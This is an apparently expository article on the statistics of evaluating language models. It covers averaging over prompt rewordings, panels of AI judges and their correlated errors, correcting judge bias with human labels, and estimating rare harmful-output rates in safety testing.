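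Averaging can have nearly the opposite effect when the model answers in whole numbers. The main experiment in *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) used 58 similar prompts and 1.7 million queries to have the language model Gemma3 27b rate the research quality of 2,780 health and life science articles from 1 to 4. The study compared the ratings with one expert's by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated.

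The model gave most articles a 3, so a single rating does little to distinguish them. Suppose one article gets 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4 from five queries, and another gets 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2. If the expert rated them 4 and 1, the averages of 3.2 and 2.6 rank them correctly but are far from the expert's ratings. Averaging recovers information hidden by rounding, but it doesn't remove the bias towards 3. None of the 1.7 million queries produced a 1, so no average could be that low.

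The experiment also separated the effect of rewording from that of repetition. In every group with complete data, ten ratings from a mixture of near-identical prompts correlated better with the expert than ten ratings from a typical single prompt in that mixture. The mixture also beat the best prompt in 11 of 15 groups, but the gains were small. In one typical group, the correlation was 0.348 for the average prompt, 0.357 for the best and 0.373 for the mixture.

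Gains were much larger for five other models, each of which answered every prompt once.

| Model | Average single prompt | Best single prompt | Average of all 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.186 | 0.403 | 0.446 |
| DeepSeek R1 32b | 0.224 | 0.257 | 0.417 |
| Qwen3 32b | 0.281 | 0.326 | 0.433 |
| Magistral | 0.081 | 0.206 | 0.286 |
| ChatGPT 4.1-mini | 0.400 | 0.448 | 0.523 |
| ChatGPT 4.1-mini, token probabilities | 0.486 | 0.517 | 0.523 |

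These comparisons are between 58 queries and one, so repetition alone may explain much of the improvement. The last two rows support this. When the study used the probabilities ChatGPT assigned to each rating instead of the rating itself, a single prompt did nearly as well as all 58. Weng and colleagues also used token probabilities, which may be why averaging hardly improved their models' rankings.

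The best prompts for one model can be among the worst for another. Across the 58 prompts, the correlation between how well each worked for Gemma3 and for ChatGPT was −0.68. An evaluator without labels for the model in use therefore can't rely on a prompt that worked for another model, which is a good practical reason to average over prompts.

### How many prompts, and which average

Weng and colleagues measured every possible subset of their 15 prompts at several sizes.

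| Prompts averaged | NLL of the median subset | Range for the middle 80% of subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.536 | 1.169 to 2.070 |
| 3 | 1.024 | 0.661 to 1.283 |
| 5 | 0.890 | 0.641 to 1.110 |
| 7 | 0.831 | 0.641 to 1.015 |
| 10 | 0.684 | 0.653 to 0.908 |
| 15 | 0.684 | 0.684 |

Averaging three prompts recovers 60% of the log-loss gain from averaging all 15, and averaging five recovers 76%. Under squared error, three randomly chosen prompts would recover 71% of the gain on average. Log loss probably improves more slowly because it penalises confident mistakes heavily, and a small subset may contain no prompt whose score differs from the mistaken ones. Five prompts are a sensible minimum when there are no labels, and ten do about as well as 15.

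Mattei and Garreau prove that, for a convex loss such as NLL, adding another randomly chosen member never raises an ensemble's expected loss. The guarantee doesn't cover adding a particular prompt. When Weng and colleagues added prompts in order of their training NLL, Qwen3-VL-8B did best on HoliSafe-Bench with the first three, and adding the rest made its performance worse.

For probabilities, the mean is better than the median. The median came last of the 13 rules on NLL because it discards the outlying scores that limit the loss when most prompts produce confident but wrong scores. It would also work poorly for the research ratings, since both articles in the example have a median of 3. However, a single faulty prompt can't move the median far. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores before averaging, offers some of that protection and ranked third of the 13.

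Averaging the scores first and applying the threshold once is usually better. Thresholding each prompt first turns a 0.51 and a 0.99 into the same vote, and a majority vote can erase rare failures. If all 15 votes are wrong, the share of correct votes is zero and the log loss is infinite. The order can also change the verdict, as it did for the earlier scores of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6. Averaging first lets one extreme score outweigh two moderate ones, which helps only if the classifier's confidence in that score is justified. An evaluator can check this on labelled examples before choosing the order.

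Labels also affect how many prompts are worth running. If the labelled examples resemble the inputs the filter will receive, one prompt chosen and calibrated on them is more accurate than the calibrated mean and needs a fifteenth of the calls. If the inputs may differ, the calibrated mean is the safer choice. Both methods need token probabilities, which some providers do not provide. Hu could not get them for GPT-5.4-mini, a reasoning model, and instead used its stated confidence, a rating from 1 to 10 that the model outputs. For the six open models, where both measures were available, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities but worse at identifying likely errors.

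## Averaging over several AI judges

Rewording a prompt doesn't change which model does the grading. To reduce the influence of that model's biases, an evaluator can average its grades with those of other models. How much this helps depends on how often the models make the same mistakes, which several studies measured in 2026.

### Three kinds of panel

An evaluator can take several grades from one judge, reword that judge's instructions, or use different models.

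| Panel | Errors that can cancel | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, sampled repeatedly | Randomness in the judge's output | Whatever the judge does on average under that prompt |
| One judge, reworded instructions | Randomness, and the quirks of particular wordings | The model's own habits, such as leniency |
| Different models, same instructions | Randomness, and habits that differ between models | Mistakes that all the models make, including any that the shared prompt causes |

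*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) averages eight grades from one judge and describes the mean as a Monte Carlo estimate of the judge's expected score. That expected score may be far from the score people would give. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) splits the ranking error of a repeatedly sampled judge into bias and variance, and reports that the variance falls steadily with more computation while some bias remains.

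A single judge's repeated grades often vary little, so averaging them removes little randomness. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judges graded each response three times. LLaMA-3-8B was fully consistent on 97.3% of responses and Qwen2.5-7B on 92.3%, yet LLaMA's grades agreed less with human ratings than Qwen's did. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 86% consistency within a judge, even at a temperature of 1, and 76% agreement between judges, so there is more disagreement to average out across different models than within one.

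*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* compared ways to combine the scores one judge gives under reworded instructions. On three datasets, the plain average had a correlation of 0.54 to 0.55 with human scores, and the most common score had 0.44 to 0.47. Accepting a score only when more than half of the paraphrases agreed on it gave 0.55 to 0.63, but this rule leaves out items without a majority. When the average score was used for those items, the correlation fell below the plain average's on two of the three datasets, so much of the apparent gain probably came from skipping hard items.

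### The error of a panel

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, studied how well people and language models estimate the share of a group that would find a comment toxic. Their formula for the average of k estimates adds squared bias to the variance of a correlated average:

expected squared error = b² + rV + (1 − r)V/k

Here b is the bias the panel members share, V is the variance of one member's error around b, and r is the correlation between two members' errors. As before, adding members can't reduce the variance of the panel's average error below rV.

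For example, suppose judges score harm from 0 to 1, with b = 0.1 and V = 0.04.

| Judges | Error if r = 0 | Error if r = 0.44 | Error if r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
| 9 | 0.014 | 0.030 | 0.048 |
| Unlimited | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.048 |

The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance as the panel's. Setting V/m equal to the panel's variance and solving for m gives

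effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine judges with r = 0.44 are worth 9/4.52, or about two effective votes. With r = 0.95 they are worth 9/8.6, or about one. Adding more judges can't raise the number above 1/r, which is 2.3 in the first case. The formula doesn't include b, so a panel with many effective votes can still be badly biased.

Most studies calculate the correlation r across test items, so a mistake that every judge makes on the same item, such as rating a sarcastic threat as harmless, counts towards r. The term b then includes only what is constant across items, such as general leniency.

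### How independent AI judges are

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies as judges. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Each of these three datasets supplied 1,000 items with 100 human labels apiece, and the majority label counted as correct. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two responses.

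| Test | Error correlation, r | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

If the judges had kept their individual error patterns but voted independently, the MNLI panel would have been about 94% accurate. Even when all nine judges gave the same MNLI answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges who all agreed would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time.

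Some of these "errors" are reasonable minority readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. That can't be the whole explanation, since the panel was still worth only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Using models from different companies didn't help much. Pairs from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature for all nine judges barely changed the number of effective votes, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

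Repeated samples from one judge are even less independent. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, formed juries by sampling one model several times at a temperature of 0.7. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, the error correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the stronger MiniMax models. Five votes were therefore equivalent to about 1.0 independent votes for Qwen3 and 1.3 to 1.4 for MiniMax.

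The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time alone, 47.5% in a jury of three and 48.2% in a jury of five, a total gain of about eight comparisons out of 419. Because this judge is wrong more often than right, a majority of five independent votes would have been right only 43% of the time. Correlation between the votes limits how much voting can lower accuracy as well as how much it can raise it.

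Larger panels don't solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on items from Kohli's three language datasets and found that the panel amounted to only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. A different panel of 32, judging whether online comments were toxic, amounted to 1.68 effective votes.

### Leniency as bias and as variance

The evidence for panels looks better when the error is a judge's overall leniency. *CyclicJudge* had five models grade answers to MT-Bench from 1 to 10. GPT-5.2's answers received an average score of 7.91 from Qwen 2.5 7B, 8.49 from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 8.67 from GPT-5.2 itself, 8.81 from Llama 3.3 70B and 9.71 from Gemini 3 Flash. The mean of the five is 8.72.

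Whether these offsets count as bias or variance depends on how the evaluator picks a judge, as with the choice of wording. An evaluator who always uses Gemini has a bias of about +1.0 relative to that mean. If the evaluator picks one of the five judges at random, the expected offset is zero and the variance is 0.34. If the target is the panel's mean, averaging all five judges removes the bias in the first case and the variance in the second.

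This matters for interpreting *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), which reports that groups of three judges reduce bias. The study combined ten models, four rating scales and three levels of prompt detail into 120 judge designs. Each design rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity, and 10 to 15 people rated each sentence on a scale from 1 to 7. A judge's bias was its average rating across all the sentences minus the average human rating. The study compared the average absolute bias of single judges with that of groups of three.

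| What differs within the group | Reduction, sentiment | Reduction, toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Model, with prompt and scale free to vary | 37.0% | 34.6% |
| Model only | 27.9% | 18.6% |

Varying only the prompt detail helped less. Varying only the scale appeared to help with toxicity, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when Vaugrante and Hagendorff left out an unusual scale from −3 to 3.

Suppose three judges have biases of +0.3, +0.1 and −0.1. Their biases have an average size of 0.17, while their averaged score has a bias of 0.1, which is 40% smaller. But a judge picked at random also has an expected bias of 0.1, so averaging has removed only variance across this population of judges. If offsets were independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, averaging three would reduce their average size by 42%. The 37% reduction for sentiment is close to that, which suggests that the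 models shared little leniency on this task. The gains are also small in absolute terms because single judges were off by only 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity.

These results are compatible with Kohli's because the two studies measure different errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measure a judge's bias as an average over all items, so a rating that is too high on one sentence can offset one that is too low on another. Kohli counts mistakes item by item, and judges whose ratings differ on average can still misjudge the same items. A panel is therefore more useful for estimating a model's average score than for deciding whether a particular response is harmful.

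### Rotating the judges

Running every judge on every answer multiplies the number of calls by the size of the panel. *CyclicJudge* avoids this by dividing the scenarios among the judges. With 80 scenarios and five judges, the evaluator shuffles the scenarios and sends 16 to each judge, which takes 80 calls, the same as using one judge throughout. Each judge's offset from the panel mean then has a weight of one fifth in the average, and the offsets cancel because they add up to zero by definition.

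With more judge calls per scenario, the tested model can answer each scenario several times, with the next judge in the rotation grading each new answer. The table compares four ways to use five judge calls per scenario. I calculated the variances from the paper's estimates for Qwen 2.5 7B as the tested model, excluding variance from the choice of scenarios. The last column shows how often the top model of the five tested differed from the full panel's choice.

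| Judges used | Variance of the score | Wrong model on top |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 0.951 | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 0.0067 | 33% |
| All five judges on one answer | 0.0070 | 27% |
| Rotation, one judge per answer | 0.0044 | 20% |

Most of the improvement comes from using several judges instead of one. Rotating the judges works better than assigning them at random because it uses each judge equally often. It also works better than having all five judges score one answer, because it averages over five different answers from the tested model as well as over the judges.

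Rotation cancels only each judge's average offset. If one judge is harsh only on mathematics, some of that harshness stays in the score as noise, and without shuffling, that judge might receive all the mathematics questions. An error that every judge shares doesn't cancel at all. If each judge adds the same amount s to a score, any weighted average of their scores also contains s, whatever order they take turns in. *CyclicJudge* treats the panel's mean as its target, so s counts as part of the right answer. Even if human experts would have given GPT-5.2 an 8.0, rotation would still converge on the panel's mean of 8.72.

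*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) measured the angle between AI judges' scores and human scores. Averaging five judges instead of using one reduced the angle by 7.6 to 9.5 degrees, but on one grading rubric the five-judge average was still 78 to 81 degrees from the human scores, close to a right angle. With more judges of the same kind, the average would converge on the direction the judges share, which differs from the human one.

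Shared errors are hard to detect from the judges' own answers. In a separate test of factual grading, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the majority verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of their judge designs agreed. The judges were 96.5% accurate by this standard, but a mistake they all made would have counted as a correct answer.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate quality from other shared influences on judges' scores, such as a preference for long answers. Their method looks for patterns in how the scores vary together, and it reduced aggregation error by up to 26.8% without using correct labels. By default, it assumes that quality causes the strongest pattern, so if all the judges mainly reward length, it treats length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples when this assumption may fail.

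### Correcting the score with human labels

Human labels can also correct a shared bias directly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a classical formula from medical testing. Let θ be the true share of harmful responses, q₁ the probability that the judge flags a harmful response, and q₀ the probability that it clears a harmless one. The judge then flags a share

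p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful responses and clears 70% of harmless ones. If it flags 42% of all responses, the true rate is (0.42 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60, or 20%. A panel of nine judges with the same error rates would also flag 42% on average, and would need 8,000 extra calls for 1,000 responses.

The evaluator has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from labelled responses, which adds variance. A simpler alternative, the difference estimator, subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled responses from the raw rate. The next table assumes a true rate of 20%, 200 labelled responses drawn at random, and a judge that has graded so many other responses that the sampling error in its raw rate is negligible. Standard errors are in percentage points.

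| Method | Uncorrected rate | Standard error, formula above | Standard error, difference estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with q₁ = 90%, q₀ = 70% | 42% | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| Judge with q₁ = q₀ = 90% | 26% | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Judge with q₁ = q₀ = 95% | 23% | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| The 200 human labels alone | – | 2.8 | 2.8 |

With the weakest judge, both corrections are much better than the raw score, but using the human labels alone is better still. With the formula above, a judge with equal q₀ and q₁ can beat the labels alone only if both exceed about 85%, and the threshold is higher when harmful responses are rare or very common. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven recent judges was good enough on Chatbot Arena, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

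The difference estimator is more precise in every row, but it depends on the labelled responses having the same mix of harmful and harmless responses as the test. If half the labelled responses are harmful, the first judge's rate on them is only 10 points too high, so the difference estimator turns 42% into 32%. The formula based on q₀ and q₁ still gives 20%, because it treats harmful and harmless responses separately.

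Both methods assume that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the labelled responses and on the test. This assumption can fail when the task changes. In *CyclicJudge*, Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on a benchmark of mental health support. The labelled responses should therefore come from the same kind of material as the test.

Human labels are noisy too when opinions differ. In Amin and colleagues' data, one model's estimate of the share of women who would find a comment toxic was about as accurate as averaging three to five women's own answers. If the target is a group's opinion, each labelled item therefore needs several raters. When the main problem is that judges differ in leniency, adding judges is cheaper than collecting human labels. When the judges share a large bias, even a modest number of labels can help correct it, whereas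 adding similar judges cannot.

### The case for diverse panels

Kohli's comparison with the best single judge is a demanding test of panels, because finding the best judge requires the correct labels. The nine judges' average accuracy on MNLI was 67.5%, so the panel's 72.0% was a clear improvement on a judge picked without labels. Kohli makes a similar point about an influential 2024 study by Verga and colleagues, which favoured diverse panels and compared them with the average judge.

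The best judge also changes with the task. Vaugrante and Hagendorff ranked their ten models under each of twelve combinations of prompt and scale. Five models came first at least once for sentiment, and six did for toxicity. Using a panel protects against picking a poor judge, even if the panel seldom beats the best single judge.

Averaging sometimes beats the best single judge. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, cites a study in which pooling three models' marks raised agreement with expert examiners by up to 0.15 over the best of the three. The study measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large disagreements most.

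Li and colleagues show that a panel's accuracy also depends on which judges are in it. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. On each of the four datasets, they found a replacement that raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56%. The judges removed ranked among the six most accurate, and those added ranked between 15th and 32nd. The strongest judges were partly redundant, so weaker ones that made different mistakes improved the panel more. The search needed human labels, and because it picked the best of many candidate panels, the gain in accuracy may be smaller on new items.

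Three to five judges are enough for most purposes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found little further reduction in bias beyond three, and five of Kohli's nine judges provided 90% of the panel's effective votes on MNLI. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would provide only 2.6 effective votes. Halving the correlation to about 0.2 would help more, raising the nine judges from 2.2 effective votes to 3.5.

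## Testing whether the gain is bias or variance, and what the average hides

When averaging scores over reworded prompts reduces the error, an evaluator can run a small experiment to find out whether the reduction came from bias or variance. The experiment requires two independent ensembles per item and some items with trusted answers. The same results can also show failures that the average hides.

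### The procedure

1. State the target and the baseline. The target might be the share of a human panel that would call a message harmful. The baseline might be the original wording or one random rewording.
2. For each item, draw two independent ensembles of B rewordings, with averages A₁ and A₂. Both vary around the same mean m with variance v/B, so half of (A₁ − A₂)², averaged over items, estimates v/B. This step needs no labels.
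3. On a reference set, where the target T is known, compute the average squared error of A₁ and A₂.
4. Subtract the remaining variance, v/B. What is left is the squared bias.

Suppose the two averages for a message are 0.60 and 0.70, and the target is 0.90. The squared errors are 0.09 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.065. Half the squared difference between the averages is 0.005, which estimates the variance. Subtracting it from the mean leaves an estimated squared bias of 0.060. Multiplying the two errors, −0.30 and −0.20, gives the same answer. The bias estimate for one item is very noisy and can be negative, so only the average over many items is informative. Each item should also get its own random rewordings if possible, because if all items share the same few, adding items doesn't make the variance estimate much more reliable.

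Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured bias and variance for a fixed model in a similar way. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in GPQA, changing the random seed and the worked examples in the prompt each time. They averaged the model's stated probabilities over groups of B answers, with B up to 32, and compared ten non-overlapping groups of each size. The variance fell in proportion to 1/B, and the bias stayed the same.

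Noise in the reference labels can be mistaken for bias. If 80% of people would call a message harmful, the share among five random raters has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2/5 = 0.032, and step 4 would count all of it as squared bias. Amin and colleagues had at least 50 people rate each comment in their toxicity data, which would cut that variance to 0.0032 or less. With fewer raters, an evaluator can split them into two groups, with average ratings T₁ and T₂, and average the product (A₁ − T₁)(A₂ − T₂) over the items. The noise in the four averages is independent, so it cancels in expectation.

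### A worked fit

Repeating the measurement at two ensemble sizes gives the split without a separate variance estimate. The earlier formula for the expected squared error can be written as

error = a + b/B

where a is the squared bias and b is the variance of a single result. Suppose the error is 0.090 at B = 1 and 0.050 at B = 5. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.8b = 0.040, so b = 0.050 and a = 0.040. With 15 rewordings, the predicted error is 0.040 + 0.050/15, or 0.043.

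Suppose also that the original wording has an error of 0.060 and the model is deterministic, so all of this error is squared bias. The table shows the change from each baseline to the 15-prompt average.

| Baseline | Error of baseline | Change in squared bias | Change in variance | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random rewording | 0.090 | 0 | −0.047 | −0.047 |
| Original wording | 0.060 | −0.020 | +0.003 | −0.017 |

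As in the earlier examples, averaging improves on a random rewording only because it lowers variance, and it improves on the original wording only because it lowers bias. An average of two rewordings would have an error of 0.065, which is worse than the original wording.

Two measurements always fit the formula exactly, so checking it requires a third ensemble size. If the measured error at B = 15 were 0.055, and sampling error couldn't explain the difference from the formula's prediction, the rewordings within each ensemble would probably not be independent. This could happen if a language model wrote each rewording by lightly editing the previous one.

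The fit also can't show whether the 15 rewordings are all the acceptable wordings or only a sample of them. The predicted error is the same in both cases because sampling without replacement from a fixed pool also gives a straight line in 1/B. If the 15 are all the acceptable wordings, no variance is left, and the whole 0.043 is squared bias.

### Three controls

The fit shows how much of the error is bias but not what changed it. Three further comparisons help with that.

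The simplest control is to repeat the original prompt B times and average the results. This uses as many calls as the rewordings do, so it separates the effect of new wording from the effect of asking more often. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, compared the variation from repeating a prompt with the variation from changing its framing. They asked 29 models 20 short questions, mostly factual, under a neutral framing and two framings with an irrelevant cue, such as the offer of a tip or a threat. Each model answered each version 20 times, and an AI judge grouped compatible answers. Wherever the answers varied appreciably, the variation within a single framing was several times the extra variation between framings. For models like these, repeating one prompt might achieve most of what rewording does, although repetition should make no difference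 to first-token probabilities, which involve no sampling.

The next control is to calibrate the original prompt's score on labelled examples. Calibration removed most of the averaging gain in the vision-language experiments described earlier. Without labels, an evaluator can try batch calibration, which adjusts scores using the model's outputs on a batch of unlabelled inputs. Weng and colleagues applied it to a randomly chosen prompt, and it lowered the log loss in 9 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark. The 15-prompt mean had a lower log loss than the calibrated prompt in all 14, so batch calibration takes less compute but couldn't replace averaging there.

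The last control is to fix every choice, including the rewordings, the number of draws and any calibration, and then test on new data. Rerunning the old items isn't enough. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. If both models are deterministic, every rerun gives the same two scores. But a new set of 100 questions would typically move each score by about 5, so a difference of 2 is weak evidence that one model is better.

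| Control | If it matches the gain from averaging | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the original prompt | The gain came from averaging out random sampling | The rewordings changed the expected score |
| Calibrate the original score | The gain was probably a correction of over- or underconfidence | Averaging may have added information, such as a better ranking |
| Test on new data | The gain isn't specific to the first data set | The choices fitted the first data set, or the model's bias differs on the new one |

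The evaluator should score the same items with and without averaging, and analyse the difference item by item. Wang illustrates the benefit with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the scores of two models with about 50% accuracy are treated as unrelated, they must differ by about 11 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging repeated answers lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

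### Right-or-wrong verdicts

Squared error splits into bias and variance in only one way. For 0/1 loss, which counts a verdict as right or wrong, several splits are possible. Domingos, in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications*, starts from the "main prediction", the one with the lowest average loss against all the predictions. Under squared error this is the mean, and under 0/1 loss it is the most common verdict. Bias is the loss of the main prediction against the correct answer. Variance is the average loss of the individual predictions against the main prediction. With two possible verdicts and no noise in the labels,

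error = bias + variance, if the main prediction is right

error = bias − variance, if the main prediction is wrong

The minus sign is needed because any departure from the usual verdict is right when the usual verdict is wrong. Domingos was considering retrained models, but the arithmetic also holds for one model's verdicts under many rewordings. The table compares this split with the one that squared error gives when verdicts are coded as 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

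| Rewordings with the right verdict | Error of one rewording | Domingos: bias and variance | Squared error: bias² and variance | Error of a vote over many rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20 | 0 and 0.20 | 0.04 and 0.16 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 1 and 0.30 | 0.49 and 0.21 | 1 |

If a test contains one item of each kind, voting removes all the variance but raises the average error from 0.45 to 0.50. Domingos also criticises six earlier ways of splitting 0/1 loss into bias and variance, including one in which variance can be negative and one by Breiman that is undefined for a single item.

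The choice of measure matters in a current dispute about whether larger models fail more erratically. Hägele and colleagues measured the share of a model's error that is variance, and found that it rose with model size in several settings, especially on hard tasks. Graham and colleagues object that this share can be high for a very consistent model. They ran the original code on made-up answers to a three-option question. A model that was right eight times out of nine had a share of 1.000, the highest possible, while one that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine had a share of 0.125.

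The objection also applies if squared error replaces the log-loss split used there. With answers coded as right or wrong, a model that is right with probability p has variance p(1 − p) and total error 1 − p, so the variance share is p, the model's accuracy on the item. Hägele and colleagues report similar trends under other splits, but this is weak confirmation if those splits share the same property. Graham and colleagues applied four simpler measures of inconsistency to three families of open models, and all four fell from the smallest model to the largest.

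An evaluator should therefore report the variance itself as well as its share of the error. For verdicts, it is even clearer to count how many errors the ensemble corrected and how many it introduced.

### One set of results, four failure rates

Suppose a safety filter misses each harmful request under 20% of wordings, independently from one wording to the next. An evaluator tests five wordings of each request and counts a miss only if most of them get through. The reported rate is the probability of at least three misses in five:

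10(0.2³)(0.8²) + 5(0.2⁴)(0.8) + 0.2⁵ = 5.8%

Other ways of summarising the same results give very different rates.

| How the evaluator counts a miss | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| Average over the five wordings | 20% |
| Most wordings get through | 5.8% |
| At least one wording gets through | 67% |
| All five wordings get through | 0.03% |

If the deployed filter checks each message once, its users face the 20% rate. The 5.8% rate would apply only if the filter itself reworded every message five times and followed the majority verdict. The 67% rate is relevant to someone who can keep trying new wordings.

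If the filter instead missed 20% of requests under every wording and caught the rest every time, all four rates would be 20%. Readers who see more than one of the rates can therefore tell whether failures are concentrated in a few requests or spread across many.

### Rare failures

The plain average has the same limitation. A model that fails on 1% of attempts at every prompt has the same average as one that always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the others. In 100 attempts at any one prompt, the first model has a 63% chance of failing at least once.

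Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gave four models the same 90 safety and security prompts, 3 times each and then 100 times each, at temperature zero. Every model failed at least once on more of the prompts with 100 attempts than with 3. Some of that increase comes simply from trying more times. A prompt with a 1% failure rate has a 3% chance of failing at least once in 3 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. More attempts don't change the expected failure rate, but they show which prompts the failures come from.

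The results of these tests depended heavily on the definition of failure. Gemma 3N E4B gave harmful answers 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS 20B 1.3%, a ratio of about 4. Including other answers that failed to refuse raised the rates to 19.5% and 1.7%, a ratio of 11. Including gibberish as well raised GPT-OSS 20B's rate to 7.8% and cut the ratio to 2.5.

Broadwater converts the rates for harmful answers into about 5,400 and 1,300 expected incidents per 100,000 queries. He cautions that repeated answers may be correlated, which would make the uncertainty larger than his formulas give. Correlation wouldn't change the expected counts, but they assume that real queries resemble the test prompts. Most users rarely send requests like these, so the rate across all traffic should be much lower.

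Some failures are too rare to appear in 100 attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. They first took one answer per request at temperature 0, then sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 attempts |
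|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An AI judge labelled the answers, and with so many attempts even rare false alarms matter. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer. But the same judge flagged far fewer requests for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms alone probably don't explain the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

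Harmless rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated rate of harmful answers was 0.02% under the original wording and 45% under the worst of 25 rewordings. If the other 24 rewordings had stayed at 0.02%, the average would have been 1.8% and the median 0.02%. A developer who saw only those two figures would not know that one ordinary phrasing produces a harmful answer almost half the time.

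Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case among new requests. If a share s of requests have a failure probability above some limit, the chance that n new requests include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. With s = 0.1% and n = 1,000, that chance is 63%. The forecasts matched held-out requests well, but the test was fairly easy because rewordings of the same original request appeared on both sides of the random split.

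A system that shows no failures in testing can still fail many times at scale. If 3,000 independent results include no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures per million queries.

Developers can make pre-release tests more like real use by replaying past conversations with the new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that estimates made this way were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but the method can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times in a billion messages, so OpenAI still considers targeted tests necessary for rare risks.

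Angell and colleagues matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but their method requires access to the model's weights. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and devote more of their sampling to partial answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that underestimates miss real failures and overestimates waste auditing effort.

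Any such probability also depends on which prompts count as possible inputs. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) found that their estimates changed substantially with the prompt distribution, and they advise against reading these estimates as rates in real use.

### What to report

An averaged score should come with at least six other pieces of information. The examples below continue the worked fit, and the worst case is invented.

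| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | Share of a human panel that would call the message harmful |
| Perturbations | Rewordings of the instruction, sampled from a published pool |
| Number of draws | 15 rewordings per message, one call each |
| Spread | Standard deviation of 0.22 across rewordings, and 0.06 for the average of 15 |
| Worst case | 31% of harmful messages missed under the worst of the 15 rewordings |
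| Unaveraged score | Squared error of 0.060 with the original wording, and 0.043 with the average |

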